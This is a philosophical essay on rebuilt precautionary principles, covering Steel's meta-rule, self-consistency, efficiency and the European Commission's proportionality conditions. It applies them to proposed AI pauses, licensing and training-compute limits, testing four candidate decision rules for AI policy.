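# Proportionality and consistency in rebuilt precautionary principles, and what they ask of AI pauses, licences and scaling limits

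## Strong precaution, the objection to it, and the rebuilt principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about how to act when an activity might cause serious harm but scientists don't yet know whether it will. Governments use it mostly in environmental and public-health policy, where they often have to make decisions about chemicals, crops and emissions years before the evidence is complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger to the lungs because nobody had proved the causal link. By the time it was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

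Since the 1980s the precautionary principle has entered many environmental treaties, and critics have called it empty, irrational or both. Some philosophers have responded by rebuilding it, keeping the demand for early action but adding three requirements. The action must be proportionate to the threat, the principle that recommends it must not also rule it out, and similar hazards must be treated alike. These requirements can also be used to judge proposals to pause, license or cap the development of advanced artificial intelligence, where the feared harms are grave and the evidence for them is incomplete.

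### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which tells states to apply a "precautionary approach" according to their capabilities. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, a state may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It may still wait for other reasons, such as the price of the measure, without breaching the principle. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor John Applegate (2002) calls this the most authoritative formulation because so many states accept it and no credible rival exists. He also points out that it does not specify the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and how persuasive it must be.

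Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding text. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), precautionary measures "should be taken" whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The proponent of the activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. The participants complained that existing methods gave new products the benefit of the doubt and then left victims with the difficult task of proving injury.

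Weak precaution is the basic Rio idea that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. Strong precaution takes the Wingspread burden of proof literally, so any activity with a scientifically plausible route to serious harm must be restricted until its proponents show that it is safe. The Wingspread participants did not go quite that far, since they also asked for every alternative to be examined, including no action. Applegate finds no official text that requires bans in absolute terms, and he argues that negotiators have steadily weakened the stronger versions. Strong precaution is therefore better understood as one end of a scale than as the law of any treaty.

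### Risk, uncertainty and cost-benefit analysis

Decision theorists use "risk" for a situation in which the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as a roulette player can. Under "uncertainty", the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only vague ones. A food authority with a single worrying study on rats is closer to uncertainty than to risk. Under "ignorance", the decision-maker cannot list all the possible outcomes.

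Cost-benefit analysis works best under risk. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, analysts give each outcome a money value, based on what people would pay to secure it or would accept as compensation for it. They then multiply each value by its probability, add up the results, and prefer the option with the highest total. Suppose that banning an additive would cost €20 million, and that the additive, if harmful, will cause €5 billion worth of illness. If *p* is the probability that it is harmful, the expected benefit of the ban is *p* × €5 billion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.4%. Now suppose that toxicologists cannot say whether *p* is nearer 0.04% or 4%. The calculation then cannot show whether the ban is worth its cost, and an authority that acts only once someone has shown that benefits exceed costs will do nothing.

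### The dilemma objection

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), uses the name "dilemma objection" for an argument against both the weak and strong readings of the principle. Critics argue that the weak reading is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. They argue that the strong reading is incoherent because regulations carry risks too, and when a regulation could plausibly cause serious harm, the principle requires both adopting and restricting it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this second argument, objecting that the strong principle leads to paralysis. Steel (2011), in *Robust Decision Making and the Dilemma Objection to the Precautionary Principle*, noted that critics who pose the dilemma typically want some form of cost-benefit analysis instead.

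Steel illustrates the second half with an example from the philosopher Per Sandin. Surgeons prescribe antibiotics to protect patients against infection, but heavy use of antibiotics also encourages resistant bacteria, so strong precaution counts both for and against the prescription. Sandin responds that each application of the principle belongs to a context in which one danger is salient. Before an operation that danger is infection, so resistance is not considered. Steel finds no justification for disregarding a plausible and significant side effect in this way, and it is hard to disagree, since a hospital needs to consider resistance when it writes its prescribing policy.

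Other defenders apply the principle only when the evidence for a threat meets a fixed threshold. This rules out far-fetched worries, but the contradiction returns when the evidence for the precaution's own harmful side effects meets the same threshold. Still others correctly reply that precaution need not mean prohibition, since officials can choose labels, dose limits or further research. This does not answer the objection, because mild measures can also have harmful side effects. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the contradiction by confining precaution to cases in which the measure is sure to avert a possible catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks. Steel thinks that this arguably makes the principle trivial, because nobody disputes such precautions and real policy usually involves hard trade-offs.

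### Steel's three parts

Steel's reply has three parts, and the first is close to the weak reading. The Meta-Precautionary Principle, or meta-rule, is that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. An official cannot use it alone to decide whether to permit 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. It constrains the rules by which officials choose such numbers, and excludes any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Steel holds that some widely used rules, including a common form of cost-benefit analysis, fail this test. If he is right, the weak reading is not trivial. He also does not define scientific uncertainty as decision theorists do, so the meta-rule can apply even where probabilities are available, as Neil Manson observes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

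The second part is a rule for action. If a threat meets a certain *harm condition*, and the evidence for it meets a certain *knowledge condition*, then the authorities should take a certain *precaution*. The harm condition sets the kind and size of harm that matters, and the knowledge condition sets how good the evidence must be. Specifying both conditions and the precaution produces what Steel calls a version of the precautionary principle. In one of his examples, the mere possibility that an activity leads to irreversible harm is enough for a ban. In another, some scientific evidence of irreversible harm is enough to require a substitute, if one is feasible. Steel does not think that either version suits every case. Manson complains that writers on precaution, including Steel, tend to state the harm condition in words such as "catastrophic" and leave them undefined. The complaint is fair,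 because a vague harm condition makes the whole version vague.

The third part, proportionality, limits which versions and precautions are acceptable. It usually means that the response should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel replaces this with two more precise requirements. *Self-consistency*, which he calls "consistency", means that the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that the authorities should take the least costly of the precautions that pass the first requirement. Self-consistency is his answer to the charge of incoherence, because a version that recommends against its own measure cannot justify it. The meta-rule still applies, so nobody may use an unfinished comparison of costs as grounds for continual delay.

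Suppose a well-run feeding study finds that a common bread preservative causes liver tumours in rats, and nobody has yet studied people who eat it. A food authority adopts this version of the precautionary principle: if at least one well-run animal study indicates (the knowledge condition) that a way of making food will cause serious illness in consumers (the harm condition), then producers must stop making it that way (the precaution). This version satisfies the meta-rule because the lack of human data does not block the precaution.

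Having bakers leave out the preservative without replacing it fails if animal studies as good as the rat study link toxins in bread mould to liver disease. Bread without preservative goes mouldy sooner, so the version of the principle that recommends preservative-free bread would also recommend against it. Switching to a second preservative with a clean record passes. So does a lower dose of the first, provided that the rat study and others like it give no sign of harm at that level. Under efficiency, the authority should then choose the cheaper of the two. The three blanks have to be filled together, because the knowledge condition affects which measures pass. If the authority had weakened that condition to "it is possible that", almost every measure would have failed, since someone can imagine a harm from almost any preservative and from doing without.

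### The European Commission's conditions

Officials had reached similar requirements in a different way. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) followed a request from the EU's member governments for clear guidelines, and one of its stated aims was to stop states from using precaution as disguised protectionism. It is guidance and does not alter the treaties. Its version of the meta-rule is that the absence of proof of cause and effect, or of a quantified probability of harm, should not justify inaction.

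The Commission starts from a "chosen level of protection", the amount of risk that a society decides to accept. René von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, stresses that this choice is political and that states make it with or without a precautionary principle. Precaution applies when a product or activity threatens that level and the science is too uncertain to settle the matter. Any measure should then meet the following conditions, illustrated with the bread preservative.

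| Condition | What the Commission asks | In the bread case |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure achieves the chosen level of protection without aiming at zero risk, and officials consider less restrictive measures that protect equally well | A lower dose comes before a ban if it protects consumers as well |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable situations receive the same treatment and different situations do not, unless there are objective grounds | Imported and domestic loaves face the same limit |
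| Consistency | The measure is comparable in nature and scope to measures in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete | The limit resembles those on well-studied preservatives |
| Benefits and costs | Officials compare action with inaction over the short and long term, and not only in money | Mould and wasted bread count, and so do tumours |
| Review | The measure stays while the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high, and new findings can change it | A good study of human consumers reopens the question |

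A total ban can meet these conditions. The Commission accepts that a ban is sometimes the only possible response, though in other cases it would be disproportionate. The summary of the Communication adds the condition that a measure should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. European law already does this for some products by requiring prior approval. Businesses must do the scientific work to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before these can go on sale. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger.

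In the Commission's list, "consistency" is a comparison between hazards, as it is for the philosopher David Resnik when he asks officials to apply precautions consistently. Under this requirement, better called *cross-hazard consistency*, hazards that are alike in the relevant respects must meet comparable precautions. Steel's self-consistency instead concerns a single version of the principle and the measure that version recommends. Either can hold without the other. An authority that removes every suspect preservative from every food treats like cases alike, but each of its orders may fail self-consistency because the food could then grow dangerous mould. If the authority instead switches to a different preservative in bread but ignores identical evidence about sausages, its measure for bread is self-consistent, but it fails cross-hazard consistency. The Commission's list has no exact counterpart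 to self-consistency, though the examination of benefits and costs comes closest. It requires an overall advantage in reducing risk, which rules out a measure that introduces as much danger as it removes.

"Proportionality" also has two meanings. Steel uses it to mean self-consistency plus efficiency. Legal proportionality, as von Schomberg sets it out from European Community law, requires that a measure be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, that it be the least onerous of the suitable measures, and that its disadvantages not be disproportionate to the aim. The "least onerous" requirement resembles Steel's efficiency. The last requirement goes beyond efficiency, because a court can strike down even the least onerous suitable measure if its burdens are too great for what it achieves.

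### The AI terms

Steel states the meta-rule for environmental threats, and the Commission had the environment and health in mind, so applying either to AI is an extension. Discussing that extension requires a few technical terms. The AI models at issue acquire their abilities in training, when computers repeatedly adjust the models' internal numbers in response to large amounts of data. *Training computation* is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, so which models qualify changes as newer ones arrive.

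Three measures can fill the third blank of a version about AI. A *pause* halts some part of AI development, either for a set time or until a condition is met. *Licensing* requires developers to get official permission before they train, release or operate a model, much as European law requires prior approval for food additives. A *scaling limit* caps training computation or capability, and the cap may be fixed or may rise once developers have put certain safeguards in place. Caps on computation and caps on capability require different evidence, because a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before starting it but has to test a model to find out what it can do.

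## Does the decision rule let uncertainty block action?

The meta-rule applies to decision-making procedures, so officials can use it before they have any particular ban or limit in mind. They check what a procedure recommends when nobody can quantify the harm. The procedure fails if it gives no answer or requires them to wait for estimates that may never be available.

### Requiring proof before acting

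Steel's answer to the charge of triviality depends on a common form of cost-benefit analysis. As Steel describes it in a passage quoted in Manson's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, authorities may take a precaution only once someone has shown that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

To show this, analysts need a probability for every possible outcome, and Steel stresses that these estimates must also be informative. An authority without such estimates leaves a suspect chemical on the market only because it doesn't know enough. The manufacturer has not had to show anything, and each missing estimate counts in favour of the status quo.

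Governments have come close to adopting this procedure. Manson mentions an executive order of February 1981 in which Ronald Reagan required cost-benefit analysis of all new federal regulations before approval. Such an order breaks the meta-rule only if regulators must drop a regulation when the analysis is inconclusive. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, criticises much else in Steel's theory but accepts that the meta-rule's conflict with existing practice shows that it is not trivial.

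A defender of expected-value reasoning can avoid the conflict by using rough probabilities. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* recommends this but concedes that the choice of numbers is somewhat arbitrary. For the food additive in the previous section, the probability of harm lay between 0.04% and 4%. An analyst who uses the ordinary average, 2.02%, gets an expected benefit of €101 million from the ban, about five times its €20 million cost. Another analyst, who thinks in ratios, picks 0.4%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher, and gets an expected benefit equal to the cost.

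This procedure passes the meta-rule because it always produces an answer, although the answer can depend on which of two kinds of average is used, and toxicology gives no reason to prefer either. The meta-rule therefore excludes the demand for proof but leaves expected-value reasoning available. Steel's other objections to cost-benefit analysis include that it puts all values on one scale, usually money, and that it compares only a predetermined set of options, but an analysis could have both faults even without uncertainty.

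The meta-rule also doesn't make uncertainty a reason for acting. In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart rejects strong precaution, arguing that uncertainty as such does not justify it. Someone can agree with him and still accept the meta-rule, in which case they hold that uncertainty alone is never enough to justify either acting or not acting.

### Uncertainty as the lack of a well-tested model

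Thomas Boyer-Kassem reports in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015* (2019) that Steel calls a question scientifically uncertain when scientists lack a model whose predictive validity for the task is empirically well confirmed. Predictive validity is how well a model's predictions match what happens. The model might be an equation, a computer simulation or a test on animals that stand in for people. The task matters because a model that is reliable for one purpose can be useless for another. An insurer's life tables predict fairly well how many 40-year-old customers will die next year in ordinary conditions, but they poorly predict deaths in a new epidemic.

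Under the decision theorist's definition, uncertainty ends once someone has assigned precise probabilities. Steel's definition also requires evidence that the probabilities can be trusted. Hansen and Tickner describe a case that shows the difference in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In 1975 the Rasmussen report on American nuclear plants estimated how often to expect an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The estimates ranged from one in 250 reactor-years to one in 25,000. Officials could calculate with these probabilities, but the estimates left out human error, and nobody had good evidence that a model without it could predict accidents in plants run by people. The question was therefore still uncertain on Steel's definition, so the meta-rule applied.

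On this account, uncertainty comes in degrees because confirmation does. A model may have passed two tests or two hundred, in conditions close to those of interest or far from them. A regulator therefore can't escape the meta-rule just by producing a number. But the definition doesn't settle how well confirmed a model must be before officials may rely on it. Steel accepts that judgements about sufficient evidence depend partly on values, because they involve weighing the burden of needless regulation against the harm of regulating too little.

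### The historical argument

Steel's main reason for accepting the meta-rule is historical. He claims that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems only after long and damaging delays, and have seldom rushed into regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. If institutions mostly err towards delay, a rule that pushes them towards action should bring them closer to balance. The argument works only if he is right about this record and the pattern is likely to continue.

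In the case studies behind the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, effective action usually came years or decades after a hazard was identified, and in some cases more than a century after. Between 1898 and the 1920s, investigators gave clear warnings about asbestos and recommended mortality studies. Nobody systematically monitored workers' health, although the techniques existed. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, hundreds of thousands of people have died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos.

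The British response to BSE, the cattle disease identified in 1986, comes closest to what the meta-rule forbids. Ministers reassured the public by citing an absence of evidence when hardly anyone was looking for any. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, the sheep disease that many suspected was the source, did not begin until 1996.

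These cases cannot show how often delay is a mistake, because the editors chose them as failures of precaution. Some were also not failures of any decision rule, because a rule for handling uncertain threats cannot help when nobody suspects a threat. For example, until 1974 no scientist had proposed how chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer.

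Evidence of overreaction is harder to find. The agency's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples for their first volume of case studies, and received none that they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the literature for alleged cases. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists 88 and accepts only four:

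- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which they wrongly believed caused cancer in humans.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills dangerous microbes.

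The swine flu programme did the most damage. It began after twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before the programme ended. Some of them died as a result. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long.

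About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and another third remained unresolved. Others had never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. But the figure of four depends on a strict definition. Hansen and Tickner count a case only if authorities imposed a measure and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. This excludes an extremely expensive rule against a tiny but real risk, and a needless rule on a question that scientists have yet to settle.

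The definition may therefore leave out some of the worst overreactions. The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution* gives the example of American drug regulation, which was once so strict that it delayed effective treatments. Nuclear power is a larger and more disputed case. The risk analyst John Graham argues that precaution stopped the construction of new American plants after Three Mile Island and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already declining because of its costs. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned plants by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122. Because these delays came before the accident, they are good evidence that it didn't cause the decline, but they don't show that fear had no part in prolonging it.

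The record supports a narrower claim than Steel's, that authorities have rarely regulated dangers that proved not to exist and have often been slow to act on real ones. The total cost of over-regulation is unknown. The narrower claim is probably enough to justify the meta-rule, since that only requires showing that uncertainty has been a bad reason for delay. Justifying a general presumption in favour of restriction would require much more.

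### Objections to Steel's use of the record

Boyer-Kassem thinks Steel applies the principle well beyond the evidence for it. The historical cases concern health and environmental catastrophes for which there was a plausible mechanism. But Steel lets both the harm condition and the knowledge condition vary, and he discusses pre-emptive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. In an earlier review, *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?* (2016), Boyer-Kassem asks whether governments could also invoke the principle against financial crises or to justify preventive war. He worries that the demands of precaution could become overwhelming.

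The objection holds against any automatic extension. Each new field needs its own evidence about which mistake is more common, and in war it would be reckless to assume that unnecessary action has been rare. Boyer-Kassem himself thinks extensions are possible and suggests economics as a natural candidate.

Munthe's objection is more basic. To call a delay an error, he argues, Steel needs an ethical account of why the harm outweighed what people gained in the meantime, and Steel deliberately avoids ethical theory. His theory therefore "hangs in the air normatively speaking". For asbestos this matters little, because almost any ethical view condemns hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. It matters more when the delayed restriction would have taken away something of great value. (Munthe also argues that Steel gives too little help in choosing between versions of the principle, which is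 a matter for the next section.)

Munthe adds that nobody knows whether applying the meta-rule would have improved outcomes, and the historical record partly supports him. The European Environment Agency's editors found that decision-makers ignored even "loud and late" warnings about asbestos and sulphur dioxide because of short-term economic and political interests. A rule about uncertainty would not have removed those interests, but it might have stopped decision-makers from using uncertainty as a respectable excuse for serving them, as in the official reassurances about BSE.

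Manson complains that precaution enters Steel's system at several points, so the system counts the same harm two or three times. Steel lets concern for health and the environment influence how much evidence scientists require before they accept a conclusion. In Manson's example of genetically modified crops, scientists working this way will be more likely to report that a crop is potentially harmful. Their report goes to regulators whose government, following the meta-rule, has told them to use a precautionary decision rule. The regulators then choose a version of the principle made specifically for these crops. Manson doubts that a crop's developer would get a fair hearing.

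He is right about the risk, but the meta-rule contributes least to it, because excluding procedures that uncertainty can paralyse adds no weight to any harm. The double-counting arises when scientists and regulators each add a margin of caution without knowing about the other's. If toxicologists lower a safe dose tenfold as a precaution and the regulator lowers it tenfold again, the final limit is a hundred times stricter than the data suggest. Scientists can prevent this by reporting their best estimate separately from any margin they add.

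### Whether the record extends to AI

None of the historical cases concerns AI, so the argument applies to AI only if the causes of past delay are present there too. Steel says that precaution is typically needed when a short-term gain, often for an influential party, is set against an uncertain or distant harm. Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, found that companies expected to profit by continuing in virtually every case they reviewed. AI developers also earn money from their models now, while the gravest harms people fear are uncertain and in the future. This is a good reason to expect the same bias towards delay.

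Other features of AI weaken the comparison. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, whereas some harms from AI, such as fraud, can become visible within weeks, which gives regulators a chance to correct their mistakes. Overreacting may also do more harm. A country that bans one food additive can use another, but a country that restricts a general-purpose technology might give up benefits in medicine, science and many other areas at once, and nobody could identify the discoveries that did not happen. In this respect, restricting AI is more like delaying a drug than labelling saccharin.

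The record therefore gives some support to the meta-rule for AI, and much less to the idea that restricting AI would do little harm. The meta-rule can also be defended without the historical record. A procedure that requires proof gives the same recommendation for a minor nuisance and a possible catastrophe when the evidence for both is incomplete, which is a poor way to treat a grave threat from any technology. This argument rests on the ethical premise that worse harms call for a readier response, so it concedes part of Munthe's point.

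### Four rules for AI policy

Under the first rule, a government acts only after an AI system has demonstrably caused serious harm. This rule fails because the absence of proof blocks every earlier measure, and proof of an irreversible harm would come too late to help. Where harms are small and reversible, waiting for proof can be a sensible way to learn from experience, and the meta-rule does not apply because it covers only serious threats.

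The second rule allows action only when experts agree on a probability of harm. It fails when they disagree, which is likely when nobody has a well-tested model of the danger. It also lets anyone who benefits from delay prolong it by keeping the dispute going. Hansen and Tickner report that some industry groups and think tanks appear to have manufactured doubt to hold off regulation. The government could repair the rule by setting a deadline and then using the median of the experts' estimates, however far apart they are.

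Under the third rule, the government acts when a developer cannot rule out that a model has a specified dangerous capability, such as giving effective help to someone building a biological weapon. This rule passes because uncertainty leads to action. It must also cover untested models. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by not running the tests, and the absence of evidence would again count as reassurance. Manson's objection also applies. If testers treat every ambiguous result as a sign of danger, and officials demand near-certainty that the danger is absent, few models will pass.

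The last rule is to wait for further study, with no deadline. It fails if developers can keep training and releasing models during the research, because precautions can then be delayed indefinitely. It passes if they must hold back the model until the research is finished, because that is already a precaution. Even Stewart, who opposes strong precaution, wants regulators to consider the value of more information before they let a risky activity proceed. An open-ended halt may fail later tests because of its cost or its own dangers, but it does not let uncertainty block action.

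This test is easy to pass. A government that banned every new model would pass, and so would one that decided each case by tossing a coin, because both would always reach a decision. Commenting on the philosopher Jonathan Birch's extension of the precautionary principle, Klein follows Steel in treating the principle as a meta-norm, and expects laws derived from it to be less fine-grained than people would hope. A government that adopts the "cannot rule out" rule still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter, how thorough the tests must be, and whether a model that fails them calls for a warning, a delay or a ban.

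## Setting the safety target and the standard of evidence

Under the meta-rule, a government chooses the harm condition and the knowledge condition for its own version of the precautionary principle. These choices largely determine how many activities the government restricts, how early it restricts them and what is lost by restricting them.

### Steel's two steps

Steel recommends making the choices in a fixed order, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The authority first sets a *safety target*, the level of protection it wants to achieve, and defines the harm as a failure to meet that target. It then chooses the least stringent knowledge condition under which it can apply the principle consistently, meaning that at least one precaution passes the self-consistency test.

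Suppose that a food authority wants bread preservatives to cause no more than ten cases of serious illness per million consumers. It tries out knowledge conditions, starting with the weakest. If it acts whenever someone can imagine that a product misses the target, it again excludes almost every measure. Requiring a plausible mechanism fails too if scientists can describe one for every alternative. If requiring evidence from at least one well-run animal study leaves an acceptable substitute, the authority stops there and does not ask for human data. Under the meta-rule, it stops at the lowest workable standard because each further demand for evidence would allow uncertainty to delay action more.

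This standard can be lower than the one scientists use in research. Scientists mainly try to avoid false positives, which are reports of a connection that does not exist. For a regulator, a false negative may be worse, because it leaves a dangerous product on sale. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes some resistance to precaution to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that an exposure causes harm.

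Under Steel's procedure, the standard of evidence depends partly on which precautions are available. If a chemist invents a new preservative for which nobody can describe a plausible mechanism of harm, the authority can lower its standard of evidence from an animal study to a plausible mechanism, even though nobody has learned anything new about the old preservative.

A stricter target can also require stronger evidence. Suppose an animal study indicates that the only substitute causes two cases of illness per million. The substitute meets a target of ten cases per million but not a target of one. An authority with the stricter target must either loosen it or demand evidence so strong that the animal study no longer counts. An authority that aims for zero risk may therefore be able to act only when the evidence is overwhelming, which is the opposite of what it wanted.

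Boyer-Kassem notes that Steel favours a version of the precautionary principle under which authorities phase out or significantly restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism leads from it to catastrophe, although Steel allows other versions. Steel's second step assumes that officials can rank standards of evidence from weak to strong, which is not always possible. For example, neither a well-understood mechanism with no recorded cases nor an unexplained cluster of illnesses is clearly the weaker evidence.

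### Randall's scheme

In *Toward a precautionary principle framework*, the economist Alan Randall (2011) takes up other commentators' complaint that most formulations of the principle mention harm, uncertainty and action but relate them only loosely. To connect them more tightly, he proposes a general scheme in which, if evidence stronger than *E* indicates that an activity poses a threat more serious than *T*, the authorities should use a remedy more potent than *R*. The seriousness of a threat depends on both the size of the harm and its likelihood. Remedies range from averting the threat to repairing damage and, as a last resort, adapting to it.

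Randall expects a remedy both to protect people and to produce evidence about the threat. The more likely it is to produce evidence, the lower *E* and *T* may be. For example, an agency that confines a new pesticide to a few monitored farms will learn whether it kills bees, so it can act on fairly thin evidence. It would learn much less from a permanent ban, which therefore needs stronger evidence. In Steel's procedure, the standard of evidence also depends on the available precautions, but on whether they could cause harm rather than on what officials could learn from them.

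Randall reserves the principle for threats that ordinary risk management handles badly. Ordinary risk management here means estimating risks numerically and then choosing a response, often by cost-benefit analysis. In the next chapter of his book, *Threat and evidence* (2012), he writes that a precautionary principle would be foolish if it told people to avoid all risks, which is impossible, or if unfounded panic were enough to invoke it. His principle therefore covers threats with a non-trivial chance of extraordinarily great harm.

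Resnik asks for a plausible threat rather than a non-trivial chance, and he judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power and analogy with known cases. A threat can be plausible even if scientists think it will almost certainly never happen. Randall's requirement excludes such threats, which seems sensible, but someone then has to judge the likelihood. An agency that waits for proof that the chance is non-trivial breaks the meta-rule, so a rough judgement has to be enough. Officials can usually make one even when they cannot defend a precise probability.

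### Hartzell-Nichols's principle for catastrophes

The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols holds that there are many precautionary principles, each suited to a narrow range of threats. Hers applies only to catastrophes. Its eight conditions define a catastrophe, specify how much decision-makers must know before they act, and set criteria for an appropriate precaution. Under her decision-making framework for climate policy, officials gather all the available information, assess how likely the harmful outcomes are in different scenarios, and list every possible precaution with its effectiveness. They also identify who is responsible for carrying out the precaution, because people easily neglect a duty that belongs to nobody in particular.

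Hartzell-Nichols's criteria for precautions exclude some drastic measures. In *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* (2012), she discusses cooling the planet by manipulating the sunlight that reaches it. She argues that any form of this technology that itself threatens catastrophe cannot be an appropriate precaution against climate change.

Steel thinks Hartzell-Nichols's belief in many separate precautionary principles is unstable. If the principles have something substantial in common, there is really a single principle. If they do not, anyone can call anything a "precautionary principle", and the treaties that require states to follow it are meaningless. This is a good argument about treaties, but it makes little difference to an official facing a particular threat, because in Steel's terms Hartzell-Nichols has written a detailed version of the single principle, with the harm condition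 fixed at catastrophe.

*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) raises a more practical objection to principles of this type. A common form is that nobody may risk a realistic catastrophe that they could avoid at relatively low cost. Almost everyone can accept this without settling any difficult ethical question, but the paper denies that climate policy can avoid catastrophe at relatively low cost. Nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like or how to build it in time. A government that pushes ahead may also lose office to one that abandons climate policy altogether. If the remedies are themselves costly and risky, officials have to weigh risks to different groups against one another, and "avoid catastrophe" does not tell them how. The objection leaves open whether catastrophes are the right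 harm to focus on, but it shows that focusing on them does not settle the ethical questions.

### "Catastrophic" and "irreversible"

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson quotes passages from Steel's book to support his complaint about undefined harm conditions. Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He sees little reason to think that a carbon tax would cause an economic catastrophe, since an effective one would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. Manson accepts that most people would classify these two cases as Steel does, but objects that two easy cases do not define "catastrophe" and that Steel never explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Steel also calls damage "irreversible" if recovery takes a long time, and Manson asks how long it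 must take for the word to apply.

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues reply to such complaints in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that the principle need not be any vaguer than other decision rules, and that elaboration and practice can make it precise. Courts have gradually clarified "reasonable care" in much the same way. This is little help to the first officials who apply the principle to a new technology, who have no earlier decisions to consult.

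A more direct reply is that, under Steel's procedure, the authority defines the harm as missing an exact target, such as ten illnesses per million or the recovery of a fish stock within 25 years, so it no longer needs the word "catastrophic".

However, a precise target may leave out something important. If a climate target mentions only temperature, a tax that ruined a country's economy would not count as a harm, and the authority would be disregarding a serious side effect, as Steel says Sandin does. If the target covers health and the economy, officials must decide how large an economic loss is as bad as a given number of deaths. So Steel can answer the charge of vagueness only if officials settle Manson's question about comparison when they choose the target.

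### The price of precaution

Munthe argues that an authority cannot use proportionality to choose between versions of the precautionary principle. Self-consistency and efficiency apply to precautions, so they determine which measures a given version can justify, not whether the version is a good one. An authority could set the harm and knowledge conditions in innumerable ways and find proportionate measures under each, but these measures would require very different sacrifices. What Munthe calls the "price of precaution" therefore depends on the ethical judgement the authority made when it chose a version.

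Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 of 100 food additives are harmful. If the authority restricts an additive after one worrying animal study, it restricts all 5 harmful additives but also 30 harmless ones. If it waits for human data, it restricts 3 harmful additives and 2 harmless ones. The lower standard of evidence therefore restricts 2 more harmful additives and 28 more harmless ones. It is the better standard only if leaving one harmful additive unrestricted is worse than restricting 14 harmless ones. Toxicologists cannot settle this, because it depends on how people value health, choice and money.

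Steel could reply that his procedure does choose between the two standards. If both give consistently applicable versions, his second step selects the animal study because it is the less stringent standard. Munthe therefore goes slightly too far in saying that proportionality gives "scant guidance" on how to set the conditions. But the procedure would select the animal study even if it led to 1,400 needless restrictions for each harmful additive it caught. Steel could cite the historical record, in which needless restrictions appear to be rare. That would be a reason to doubt that the ratio is often so high, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the ratio when it is.

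Steel could also say that the choice of target is political. As von Schomberg pointed out about the European Union, states choose a level of protection whether or not they have a precautionary principle. Steel distinguishes what the principle recommends in a given context from whether the authorities should follow it there. They could agree that it recommends an expensive ban and still decide against the ban. This division is reasonable, but the principle then does not settle whether the protection is worth the expense.

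The two theories are compatible, as Munthe says. His ethics of risk would allow both cheap and expensive precautions, depending on the circumstances, and an authority could add Steel's requirements to it. Munthe is right on the central point. Steel's procedure helps an authority pursue a target, but the authority first needs some ethical or political reason for having that target. Randall is more open about this limit than Steel, since he says that his principle must be weighed against other moral, political, economic and legal considerations.

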